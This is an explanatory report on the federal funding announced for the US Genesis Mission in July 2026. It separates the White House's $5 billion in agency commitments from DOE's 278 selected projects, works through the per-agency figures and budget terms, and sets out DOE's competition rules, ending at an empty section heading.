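# The $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, July 2026

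## What was announced on 22 July 2026

On 22 July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). The same morning the Department of Energy (DOE), where the programme began, named 278 research projects selected through its own competition. The $5 billion covers contributions from across the federal government, while the competition draws on roughly $250 million to $293 million from DOE, or 5 to 6 percent as much.

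Both announcements were part of the Genesis Mission Summit at the Capital Hilton in Washington. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) lists Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Energy Secretary Chris Wright as opening the day together at nine o'clock. Kratsios also appeared before the House science committee, and MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reports that the White House released the $5 billion figure nearly an hour before that appearance.

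The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities among the things agencies will contribute, so some of the contribution is not cash. The White House did not break the total down by agency or say over what period the agencies would spend the money.

The Department of Energy's (DOE) own release, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), covers only the winners of the department's competition, the Genesis Mission Request for Applications (RFA). The release does not mention the $5 billion. Universities lead most of the 278 projects, and the largest is a $60 million effort in nuclear energy.

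In a separate notice that day, the Department of Energy (2026) reported a third figure, more than $800 million in support from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and nonprofits take part in the mission. Much of that support is in-kind, meaning computing time, access to AI models or staff expertise instead of money.

| Sum | Who announced it | Who contributes | What it consists of |
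|---|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | White House | More than 15 federal agencies | Research awards, funding opportunities, datasets, facilities |
| About $250 million to $293 million | DOE | DOE | Awards to the 278 projects |
| More than $800 million | DOE | Members of the Genesis Mission Consortium | Computing credits, AI models, cloud services, expertise, some direct funding |

### How the press merged the two sums

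Several outlets conflated the first two figures. The summary at the top of The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* describes agencies pledging over $5 billion to the mission, "funding 278 AI-for-science projects". Skinner (2026), writing for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, went further and reported "278 awards sharing up to $5 billion".

That reading is doubtful because $5 billion over 278 projects comes to about $18 million each, which is more than the normal maximum award. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026), which opened the competition in March, listed two sizes of award: Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million for three years. Even if the nuclear project got its $60 million and each of the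 other 277 got the full $15 million, the total would be only about $4.2 billion.

DOE exceeded its own ceiling at least once, with the $60 million award, so the ceiling alone does not quite settle the question, but the total does. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics, reports that the $60 million is about one-fifth of all the money announced for the 278 projects, which puts the total at around $300 million. It also reports that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, put DOE's share for the awards at over $250 million. On either figure, the average award is about $1 million.

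Skinner's article gives another reason to doubt its claim that the 278 DOE awards came to $5 billion. It also lists other agencies' contributions to the same mission, including more than $1.5 billion over two years from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and more than $500 million from the National Science Foundation. If the DOE awards alone came to $5 billion, the White House would have had about $7 billion to announce.

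In its release, the White House quoted Wright on "the 278 projects selected today" but did not say which money pays for them. A reader who saw only that release would naturally, but mistakenly, connect the projects with the figure in its headline. Journalists who worked from both releases avoided this mistake. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports the selections and the $5 billion as two announcements from two offices, and MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports the projects alongside the $293 million.

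The DOE awards may well be one part of the $5 billion. GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* treats them this way, listing the 278 projects as DOE's entry in a rundown of each agency's contribution. The White House release neither confirms nor excludes this. Even if so, the competition would make up at most about 6 percent of the total.

### The programme behind the announcement

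President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs DOE to bring together federal agencies' very large collections of scientific data, supercomputers and AI tools in a shared computing platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of laboratory work.

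The Genesis Mission fits DOE better than the department's name suggests. Besides handling energy policy, DOE oversees 17 national laboratories, large research centres that are mostly run by contractors and house many of the government's supercomputers. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons. The department and its laboratories have roots in the Manhattan Project, which is partly why the Genesis Mission was so readily compared to it.

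The mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy (2025) set this goal in a press release issued the same day as the executive order, promising to double both the "productivity and impact" of the country's science and engineering in ten years. The order itself does not include the goal. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) stated a more cautious intention to "dramatically expand" the productivity of federal research over the same period. By July 2026 the White House also proposed a doubling, but of "America's R&D output" rather than productivity.

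Doubling output is a different target from doubling productivity. Output can double because spending doubles, while productivity rises only if each dollar or researcher yields more. DOE also has not settled on a way to tell whether it has succeeded. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that when Gil was asked in Congress how he would judge success, he named computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the AI models, and whether scientists adopt them. Large improvements in all of these would not necessarily show that science had become twice as productive.

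The order also came without money. As Zhang reported at the time, it committed no funding, and Trump made its main instructions subject to whatever Congress appropriates. The main steps from the order to the summit were these:

- 24 November 2025: Trump signs the executive order.
- 10 December 2025: DOE announces the first awards, worth over $320 million, in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Most of the money goes to national laboratories. Zhang found that DOE had opened some of these competitions in 2024, before the mission existed.
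- February 2026: The administration publishes 26 National Science and Technology Challenges, the mission's official list of research goals.
- 17 March 2026: DOE opens the RFA, with $293 million on offer and final deadlines in April and May.
- June 2026: DOE and Japan begin a $1 billion partnership, which makes Japan the mission's first international participant.
- 22 July 2026: At the summit, the White House announces the $5 billion and DOE names the 278 projects. The list of challenges grows to 33.

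The December awards included projects older than the Genesis Mission itself, so the July figure may include money that agencies would have spent on the same work anyway. There were also reports of the opposite problem, that Gil's office had diverted research funds to the mission. Gil was disputing those reports in November 2026, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

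### What a "commitment" is

Once the two sums are distinguished, most of the remaining confusion comes from the word "commitment". Following a single grant through the federal budget stages in the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025) helps clarify the term.

Suppose a science agency wants to give a university $700,000 in fiscal year 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October 2026. Planning starts about 18 months ahead, in the spring of 2025. That autumn the agency includes the money in its request to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, which may reduce the amount. The president is supposed to send the full budget to Congress by the first Monday in February 2026. The $700,000 is still a proposal at this point, because the president's budget has no legal force.

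The money becomes available when Congress passes an appropriation, a law that permits the agency to spend a given sum for a given purpose. The budget office then releases the funds to the agency in portions. The agency chooses the university's proposal, sets $700,000 aside and signs the grant. Signing creates an obligation, a legally binding promise to pay. The agency then pays as the work proceeds, often into later fiscal years.

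If Congress has not finished its spending bills by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that typically funds agencies at about the previous year's rate. Agencies generally cannot start new activities under one unless Congress specifically allows it. Grants from a new programme would probably have to wait, though those from an existing programme might still go ahead.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes the standard glossary of budget terms. The glossary defines a commitment as an administrative reservation of funds "in anticipation of their obligation". In the example, the agency makes a commitment when it sets the $700,000 aside, after the appropriation and before the signature.

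The White House must have used "commitment" more loosely, because the contributions include datasets and research facilities, which agencies do not reserve in budget accounts. The Department of War also said it was "on track" to commit most of its money in fiscal year 2027, which had not begun in July. AIP was reporting at the time that Congress was running out of time to pass that year's spending bills. A commitment in the White House's sense can therefore be money at any stage, from a signed grant to a plan for a budget that Congress has yet to approve.

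DOE used the word "commitment" much more carefully that same morning. In a note at the bottom of its list of winners, it warned that selection "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding" and that it could still cancel negotiations for any reason. The 278 winning teams therefore did not yet have a binding promise of funding from DOE on the day of the summit.

The announcement did not change how much Congress had provided for research. Kratsios told the House committee that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and acknowledged that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

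### How many agencies take part

The White House counts "more than 15" participating agencies. AIP and FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) both give 20, and the FedScoop article describes the $5 billion as the combined commitment of all 20. The figures are consistent, but none of the three sources explains why the White House count is less exact.

A likely reason is that "agency" can mean either a whole department or a body within one. The White House release lists twelve separate departments and independent agencies as participants. It also names three bodies within those departments: the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, both part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and DOE's NNSA. Counting these separately brings the total to 15, and five more such bodies would make 20.

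In his written testimony, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, Kratsios (2026) tied the money directly to a shorter list of participants: DOE, the National Science Foundation, NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the departments of War, Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Homeland Security and Transportation. He described the initiatives of these nine as "mobilizing more than $5 billion in total commitments". His list omits the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Department of the Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency, though all three have a part in the challenges announced that day. In the White House's descriptions of those challenges, they contribute mainly data, such as health records, geological surveys and chemical monitoring.

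## How the $5 billion divides among agencies

The government does not appear to have published a breakdown of the $5 billion by agency since the announcement. Most of the larger contributors published their own figures, usually on the day of the summit. These add up to about $3.6 billion, and it is unclear which agencies committed the remaining $1.4 billion or so.

*White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) describes a second package, announced on 8 October 2026, of more than $6 billion from federal agencies, companies, universities and philanthropies. Technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Universities, industry and the state of Georgia put up $1 billion for scientific computing and training, and industry and philanthropic donors gave more than $310 million for a set of research teams called X-Labs. At least $3.7 billion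 of the October package is therefore not federal money. The package doesn't show how July's total divides among agencies, and adding the two totals would mix federal commitments with other contributions.

### The agencies' own figures

The Department of War has the largest sum. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD contributes aerospace, sensor data to federal AI-for-science initiative* puts the department's plan at more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is next, with more than $1.2 billion. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) calls this "obligated FY26 and planned FY27 funding" in areas that match the mission's challenges, so NIH had already legally committed some of it by July.

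The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced three sums. The largest is $380 million in federal money for automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely. NSF's headline figure of $400 million includes about $20 million from the Astera Institute, a private philanthropy. Another $83 million goes to systems for storing and sharing data, according to CHTC's *NSF announces $83M investment in integrated data systems and services* (2026), a notice from a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* announces up to $100 million more for datasets for training AI models. Stone was running the agency at the time.

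NASA's figure is the least precise. AIP reported from the summit that the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, estimated its commitment at over $100 million "over the next few years". DOE's figure is $250 million or more for its 278 projects. Most coverage missed the Department of the Interior's figure of about $110 million for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which appears in *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* (2026).

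| Agency and purpose | Sum | Period | Status in July 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | More than $200 million | FY2026 | Planned, with the year under way | Military & Aerospace Electronics |
| Department of War | More than $1.3 billion | FY2027 | Planned, with the year not yet begun | Military & Aerospace Electronics |
| NIH | More than $1.2 billion | FY2026 and FY2027 | Part obligated, part planned; no split published | NIH |
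| NSF, cloud laboratories | $380 million | Four years | Awards announced | NSF |
| NSF, data systems | $83 million | Not stated | Awards announced | CHTC |
| NSF, datasets | Up to $100 million | Not stated | Call for proposals, due 4 November 2026 | Skinner |
| NASA | More than $100 million | "Next few years" | Administrator's estimate | AIP |
| DOE, the 278 projects | More than $250 million | Nine months to three years | Projects selected, awards under negotiation | AIP |
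| **Subtotal** | **About $3.6 billion** | | | |
| Department of the Interior | About $110 million | FY2025 and FY2026 | First year over, second under way | Department of the Interior |
| **Total with Interior** | **About $3.7 billion** | | | |

The table sets Interior apart because it may not be part of the $5 billion. Kratsios left it out when he told Congress which agencies' initiatives made up the total. *USDA and NSF launch new AI research initiatives under the Genesis Mission* (2026), from CSA News, a magazine for crop and soil scientists, lists slightly different contributors but also omits Interior.

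Without Interior, the published figures add up to exactly $3.613 billion. The Department of War and NIH supply $2.7 billion of that, which is three-quarters of the total and more than half of the White House's $5 billion headline figure. NSF supplies about 16 percent of the $3.613 billion, and DOE, where the mission began, supplies 7 percent through its competition.

### What could fill the gap

Rounding may explain a little of the missing $1.4 billion, because most of the figures in the table are minimums, stated as "more than" a given amount. But the true sums would have to be almost 40 percent higher on average to reach $5 billion, which seems unlikely.

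Some of the gap presumably comes from the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and Transportation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Kratsios named as contributors but which gave no figures in July. The only available evidence suggests that their contributions are small. In December 2025 NIST put $20 million into two AI centres that it now counts as part of its contribution.

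NIH is a better candidate because it mentioned new funding opportunities "to be announced soon" alongside the $1.2 billion and gave no amount for them. DOE has also spent money on the mission outside the competition, including the awards of more than $320 million in December 2025. GovConWire lists those awards as earlier funding that the July announcement built on, which suggests that the new total excludes them, but the White House never clarified this. Interior mentioned both its $110 million and about $405 million that supports ongoing research and data collection, but did not say whether the $405 million includes the $110 million.

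A generous count that adds Interior's two sums, DOE's December awards and the NIST centres to the subtotal comes to about $4.5 billion, still about $500 million short of the $5 billion.

The rest could be something other than money. The White House did not say whether it had put a price on the datasets and research facilities that agencies are contributing, but federal agencies do sometimes join projects whose announced totals include the value of data. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026), an October announcement, presents a $1.8 billion effort to collect data on how living cells behave, with DOE and NIH among the partners. Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, had already put in $500 million. DOE promised more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta together promised $300 million. These add up to $1.3 billion. NIH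 is contributing existing datasets and similar resources that came out of more than $500 million of earlier federal spending, and the total reaches $1.8 billion only if that spending counts.

No source reports that the White House added up the July commitments in the same way. If it did, the $5 billion could include what a dataset cost to build years ago, even though sharing it now might cost very little.

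### Why the sums are hard to compare

The commitments cover different lengths of time. The Department of War's $1.3 billion is for one year, while NSF's $380 million is for four. The Department of War's total is about three and a half times NSF's. If NSF's money is spread evenly, it comes to $95 million a year, and the Department of War's annual amount is nearly fourteen times as large.

The starting dates also differ. Interior's two-year figure begins with fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, before the programme existed. NSF's laboratories will draw on their awards until about 2030. Dividing the $5 billion by a single number of years would therefore not give a meaningful annual rate.

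Another problem is that NIH described its $1.2 billion as "aligned", a word that could cover grants it had already awarded. For example, a hospital team might have won a five-year NIH grant in 2024 to study genetic changes in childhood tumours. NIH commonly pays such grants a year at a time, so the 2026 instalment would be obligated FY2026 money, and it would match the mission's challenge on childhood cancer. NIH could count it in full without paying the team more or asking it to use AI differently. It is unknown whether NIH counted grants like this one, because it has not published the list behind its figure. But it wrote that it "has been actively investing" in these areas, which describes spending that was already under way.

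MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative* reports that the Department of War is also aligning research funding across its biomanufacturing, health and biosecurity programmes with the mission. Stone announced an NSF letter encouraging researchers who apply to existing NSF programmes to align their proposals with the mission's goals. The letter can change what scientists propose, and so what NSF funds, but it does not enlarge the programmes.

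The commitments could still be quite valuable even if nobody spent more, because several agencies would direct their existing research at the same problems and share data and computers.

### The Department of War

The Digital Biosecurity Forge (DB-FORGE) is the only project in the Department of War's $1.5 billion with a public budget figure. The department plans to spend $30 million on it in fiscal year 2026 and projects $150 million for 2027. DB-FORGE is a high-performance computing system that the department is developing with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory. Researchers will use it for work on biotechnology, human health and biosecurity, which means protection against dangerous organisms, whether they arise naturally, escape from a laboratory or are used in an attack.

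High-performance computing divides a very large calculation among thousands of processors that work at the same time. Biosecurity involves many such calculations. When a new virus appears, for example, doctors may want an antibody, a protein that attaches to the virus and blocks it. There are far more possible antibodies than any laboratory could make. A large computer can estimate how well each of many thousands of candidates would attach, and an AI model can learn from those estimates to suggest better ones. Laboratory staff then make and test only the few dozen most promising. This example illustrates what a system like DB-FORGE can do. The department's public descriptions of DB-FORGE are much more general, and it has not announced an antibody project of this kind.

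The two sums for DB-FORGE come to $180 million, about 12 percent of the department's total. The department has described the other $1.3 billion only in broad terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spoke of expanding investment in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. He told the summit that the department was particularly interested in quantum technology and in digital twins, computer models of physical objects or systems that engineers update with measurements from the real ones. FedScoop reported that he was proud of the "really big numbers". He linked the spending to weaknesses in the defence industry and in American supply chains, which he blamed on outsourcing, and he hoped new production methods would replace the old ones.

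The department will also contribute data from decades of defence research: aeronautical measurements, hydrodynamic measurements (how water flows around hulls and propellers), and acoustic and sensor recordings. This data may prove as useful as the money. Engineers normally find out how much drag a new wing shape produces by running a detailed simulation or testing a model in a wind tunnel, and both are slow. An AI model trained on many years of past measurements can estimate the drag almost at once, so engineers could try thousands of shapes and use the slower, reliable methods only on the best few.

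Much of this information is sensitive. Military & Aerospace Electronics suggests that the long-term effect will depend on how well the government can turn research data into training material while keeping security controls in place. If the controls are strict, university scientists elsewhere in the mission may see little of the data.

### NIH and the Bio Genesis Mission

NIH's part of the effort, which it calls the Bio Genesis Mission, covers six of the Genesis Mission's challenges, including childhood cancer and the early detection of biological threats. In July, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya set a ten-year goal of halving the time a scientific discovery takes to reach the people who need it.

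NIH's web page for the programme, *Bio Genesis Mission*, states the goal differently, as doubling "the pace of biomedical innovation" within five to ten years. If pace means how quickly a discovery moves from the laboratory to the clinic, the two goals differ only in their deadlines. But pace could also mean how many new treatments arrive each year, in which case NIH could reach one goal and miss the other. Neither version gives a starting figure, so it will be hard to tell in 2036 whether the time has halved.

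AI is likely to help some stages of drug development more than others. Models can already speed up the search for a molecule that acts on a disease, but clinical trials are slow because doctors have to find suitable patients, treat them and wait to see whether they benefit or come to harm. Halving the total development time would mean shortening trials too. NIH seems aware of this, since its plans include changes to policy, governance and partnerships alongside the computing, though it has not yet specified them.

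In his launch statement, Bhattacharya acknowledged that "promises of faster discovery through AI are not new" and called scepticism "healthy", given the complexity of human biology and the sensitivity of patients' data. He said NIH had built responsible governance and data security into the programme from the start, and that AI would extend scientific judgement and peer review without replacing them.

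That answers only part of the doubt he raised. Good security should reassure patients who worry about who can see their records. But a sceptic may think that biology is too complicated for the models to predict well, or that the delays lie in the trials, and only results could settle those questions.

The first prominent step after July came in October, when NIH (2026) joined DOE and Biohub in the cell-data project, which aims to build models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or other intervention. NIH will gather its existing biomedical datasets and work with Biohub to standardize suitable ones for training. It gave no new dollar figure for this work.

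Other parts of NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), are also contributing data. HHS named the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, and ARPA-H, which funds high-risk health research. Together, the department's agencies will offer genomic, public health and safety data. HHS gave no dollar figure for this data, and it describes the Bio Genesis Mission as the centre of its contribution.

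### NSF's laboratories and data

NSF's $380 million is easier to trace than the larger sums because it has named recipients and a clear purpose. Twenty teams will share it over four years, an average of $19 million each, to set up what NSF calls programmable cloud laboratories. As in cloud computing, users will run their software on distant machines, in this case robots and scientific instruments.

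Take a chemist at a small university who wants a plastic film that conducts electricity well but does not crack when it bends. She has no robots of her own. An experiment in one of these laboratories might run like this:

1. She writes the experiment as a program: which ingredients to mix, in what proportions, how long to heat each sample, and what to measure afterwards.
2. The laboratory's software checks that its equipment can carry out the steps safely, and puts the job in a queue.
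3. Robots prepare a first batch of perhaps 100 small samples, each with a slightly different recipe. Instruments measure how well each one conducts and how far it bends before it cracks.
4. An AI model compares the recipes with the results and picks the untested recipes that look most promising.
5. The robots make those next, and the cycle repeats until a film is good enough or her time on the machines runs out.
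6. She receives the measurements, together with a record of what the machines did to every sample.

The fourth step separates this from ordinary automation. A conventional robot would work through every recipe on a fixed list, but a laboratory that uses the last results to choose its next samples can skip most of the bad recipes. The laboratory still depends on the chemist to set a sensible goal and notice when a result looks wrong. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF directorate responsible, said that researchers and students would work alongside the automated systems at every step.

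The program could also make experiments easier to repeat. Scientists often struggle to repeat each other's work, partly because written methods leave out small details. A program that robots can run has to include those details, and another team could send the same program to the same laboratory to check the result. Sending it to a different laboratory is harder, since the two may describe their equipment and data in incompatible ways. With its $20 million, Astera will help standardise data and its descriptions across the network, and it wants the teams to publish their data and results quickly and openly.

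The first laboratories cover biology, biotechnology, chemistry, metals, electronics and several other kinds of materials research, and some include DOE national laboratories as partners. They will be much better suited to work that robots can do on many small, similar samples than to fieldwork or experiments that need a specialist's hands. NSF traces the programme partly to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, so the idea is somewhat older than the Genesis Mission, though the awards are new.

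Skinner reports that the $83 million for data systems supports six centres, along with planning grants that could lead to more. American scientists keep their data in many separate collections, each with its own formats and access rules. One of the centres, led by the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin, will build a "data fabric", software that connects such collections with the computers that analyse them. A climate scientist could then find and use records from several archives without first copying and converting each one.

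NSF will spend up to $100 million more on creating datasets fit for AI. FedScoop compares the plan to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists have recorded the structures of proteins in a standard way since 1971. Google DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's shape. Most fields have no similar archive. NSF hopes that paying researchers to build such collections will lead to useful models, but the protein archive took decades to grow and NSF's call has a much shorter timeline. Proposals were not due until 4 November 2026, so NSF had not yet awarded any of this money in July.

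### NASA's archive

NASA's main contribution is its archive of more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes, satellites, planetary missions and aeronautics research, enough to fill about 150,000 one-terabyte laptops. Astronomers usually examine such data with a particular question in mind and don't examine the rest. AI tools could search all of it for patterns nobody was looking for, or match observations of the same object from different missions.

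The agency also wants to use DOE's computers to design spacecraft systems faster. At the summit, Isaacman described moving beyond the limits of chemical rockets as part of NASA's strategy for the mission.

In its own announcement, NASA gave no sum and said only that it "is exploring" how its missions, data and expertise can support the challenges. The $100 million figure is based entirely on Isaacman's estimate, and he did not say how many years it covers or which budget it comes from. It is probably the least reliable figure in the table, but it is also among the smallest, so removing it would change the overall breakdown little.

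### DOE's later commitments

DOE has made further commitments since July, and it is unclear how they relate to the $5 billion. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports $159 million in new Phase II awards in October and $96 million for early-career researchers. DOE's further commitments also include the $500 million over five years for the cell-data project. In the same week, the White House announced a joint DOE and NSF investment in autonomous laboratories, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026).

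Some of the October awards may already have been in the July total. Gil told the summit that DOE would announce more awards in the autumn, so an official adding up commitments in July could reasonably have included them. They might equally be new. Until somebody publishes the list of commitments behind the $5 billion, adding DOE's later announcements to that total risks counting the same money twice.

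### Agencies that mainly offer data and expertise

The Department of Veterans Affairs did not give a dollar figure, but it has one of the most valuable datasets in the mission. More than a million veterans have given DNA samples to its Million Veteran Program, and the department also holds veterans' electronic health records. Researchers can use both to look for genetic differences that are more common in people who later develop a disease. The plan is to use DOE's supercomputers to train models that spot health risks earlier, so that doctors can offer preventive care.

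The two departments have been doing this kind of work for a decade, in a partnership that *A landmark federal interagency collaboration to promote data science in health care* traces to a 2016 agreement. In July 2025, KFF Health News' *A Million Veterans Gave DNA To Aid Health Research* reported that agreements allowing the programme to use DOE's supercomputers were still unsigned, and that some would expire that September. This commitment, which the White House presented as a contribution to a new mission, is closer to the continuation of an old partnership that had been in some danger.

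Interior's contribution is also mostly data, although the department has published a sum. Its bureaus map mineral deposits, measure rivers and reservoirs, record earthquakes and underground rock structures, and monitor wildlife. A model that predicts drought, for example, needs long records of rainfall and river flow from many places, and only an organisation that has kept measuring for decades can supply them. There is some reason to count the $405 million for ongoing research as a contribution, because the data collection depends on it, but the department would presumably have collected most of the data without the Genesis Mission.

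The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will supply measurements of chemicals in the environment, which HHS wants to combine with long-term health studies to search for the causes of chronic disease. It is unclear whether the EPA is contributing to the $5 billion, because CSA News counts it among the contributors but Kratsios did not.

The Department of Agriculture holds a large collection of germplasm, the seeds and other plant material that breeders use to develop new crops. It wants AI tools that combine the plants' genetic records with field results and images to help breeders find useful traits such as drought resistance. In July the department was planning a competition for such tools, to be run through a research authority called AgARDA. RFD-TV's *USDA* (2026), which carries the department's release, gives the launch date only as "later this year". The department named no budget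 or prize.

NIST brings two projects that it started before the summit. It runs them with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation through the AI centres it funded in December 2025. One aims to increase American drone production tenfold in two years with the help of AI and robots. Outsiders could check progress towards that target if NIST publishes the production figure it started from. The other is a two-year project to develop AI agents that detect and repair attacks on computer systems, including those that run power grids, water treatment plants and hospitals. NIST signed an agreement with DOE, announced on 4 August 2026, to coordinate this and other work.

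IC News' *DHS S&T announces new Genesis Mission challenges* describes a Department of Homeland Security plan for AI agents that would examine the software behind the country's infrastructure. Much of that infrastructure runs on old programs or outside suppliers' code, and the people who depend on it often cannot tell exactly what the software does. The agents would use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program behaves as its designers intended. The department will also work with other agencies on detecting biological threats. Its research chief, Pedro Allende, referred to "our investments" in both fields without giving an amount.

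The Department of Transportation is working with DOE on digital twins of buildings and transport infrastructure. A twin of a bridge could use readings from sensors on the real bridge to estimate which joints are wearing out, so that engineers can repair those first. The White House release also mentions the search for longer-lasting construction materials, but does not give a cost or list the structures the department will model.

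## How DOE chose the 278 projects

The 278 projects are the easiest part of the July announcements to follow closely, because DOE published the competition's rules and a list of the winners. DOE opened the competition on 17 March 2026 and announced the results about 18 weeks later, after amending the rules three times and receiving more than 5,000 applications.

### Offices, topics and focus areas

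The Department of Energy set out the original rules in *The Genesis Mission* (2026), its request for applications DE-FOA-0003612. Six DOE offices issued it jointly: the Office of Science, which funds basic research, and the offices for nuclear energy, electricity, critical minerals, hydrocarbons and geothermal energy, and environmental management. They expected to have $293.76 million for awards.

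The offices divided the research into 21 topics. Seventeen come from the mission's official challenges, and the other four cover needs shared across the mission. Each topic contains several narrower focus areas, and Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*, a guide for applicants, puts the total at roughly 99. Advanced manufacturing, for example, has separate focus areas for chemical production, fusion components and smart factories.

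Each focus area belonged to a DOE programme with its own budget and interests, so applicants had to choose carefully. In April DOE dropped a focus area on isotope production because the programme behind it had no money in the competition. Some focus areas also favoured certain applicants. In the one on manufacturing materials for fuel cells and similar devices, DOE expected national laboratories to lead and do most of the work, according to Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, a copy of the RFA on a grants website. A university could still apply there, but its chances were presumably worse.

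### Who could apply

Universities, national laboratories, companies and most nonprofits could lead a project. Foreign institutions and other federal agencies could join a team but not lead one. The lead scientist needed a permanent post, or one that could be extended indefinitely, but did not have to be a US citizen.

An institution could lead only one application in each focus area, and a scientist could lead only one in the whole competition. A large university could therefore lead dozens of applications. Institutions and scientists could also join any number of other teams.

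DOE accepted applications only from teams. In the smaller Phase I projects, partners had to come from at least two of three groups: national laboratories and similar DOE research facilities, industry, and universities or other nonprofits. The larger Phase II teams needed at least one laboratory and one company, and DOE strongly encouraged them to include a university or nonprofit. A partner could take part without receiving DOE money if it made a real intellectual contribution.

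DOE expected companies to receive no more than about 20 percent of a project's requested budget, and required them to pay at least 20 percent of the cost of their own research. Suppose a university requests $700,000 and plans to pass 20 percent of it, or $140,000, to a partner company. The company would have to add at least $35,000 of its own money, bringing the total for its research to at least $175,000.

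The company could count cash and its employees' time towards the $35,000, but not money from other federal awards or future income from the project. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) adds a stricter rule that half of the total cost of demonstrating a technology or preparing it for sale had to come from non-federal sources, even if a university was doing the work.

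### Two sizes of award

Each Phase I team receives $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to test whether AI improves its research enough to justify a much larger investment. DOE calls such an improvement "AI advantage" and wants the teams to measure it.

For example, suppose a university and a national laboratory are looking for a better catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. Their usual method takes about 200 experiments to find a good one. In Phase I, they could train a model on their old results, use it to choose the next experiments, and count how many they need. If they need only 50, and the number keeps falling as they add data, they have a strong case for a larger award. If they need 180, the idea probably does not justify a $10 million award, and they will have spent less than $1 million to find out.

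DOE suggested measures such as better predictions, faster experiments and evidence that results improve with more data or computing power, and teams could also propose their own. This flexibility suits a competition that covers both particle physics and power grids, but it will make the results hard to compare. For example, DOE will have to decide whether a fourfold reduction in catalyst experiments matters more than a modest improvement in predicting how a fusion plasma behaves.

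Phase II awards support larger teams for three years. DOE set their size at about three to five times the Phase I level of effort per year, which gives the range of $6 million to $15 million:

- **Lower end:** $500,000 over nine months is about $667,000 a year. Three times that is $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years.
- **Upper end:** $750,000 over nine months is $1 million a year. Five times that is $5 million a year, or $15 million over three years.

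A team that believed it had already met the goals of Phase I could apply directly for Phase II. DOE expected most of the 2026 awards to be Phase I.

### The rules change in April

DOE described its changes in slides for a webinar on 21 April, which have the same title as the RFA (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). The first amendment, on 10 April, gave full instructions for Phase II and closed 12 focus areas to Phase II applications for the year. Most of the 12 concerned applied problems, such as cooling data centres and running smart factories.

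The second amendment, on 17 April, changed how teams should apply. DOE had encouraged every team member to submit its own matching application, but now it wanted a single application from the lead institution, which would pass money on to the others. The original deadline was 11 days away, so some teams had to rework their budgets and paperwork quickly. DOE still accepted separate applications and promised not to penalise them.

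On 20 April DOE moved the Phase I deadline from 28 April to 1 May. Teams applying directly for Phase II were supposed to send a letter of intent by 1 May and a full application by 19 May. On 27 April DOE told applicants that it was handling "an unusually large number of applications" and was initially assigning all of them to one programme manager.

Applicants could use AI to help write their applications, but had to disclose it unless they used it only to edit their own draft. DOE warned that submitting a machine-generated project description might count as research misconduct.

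### Review and results

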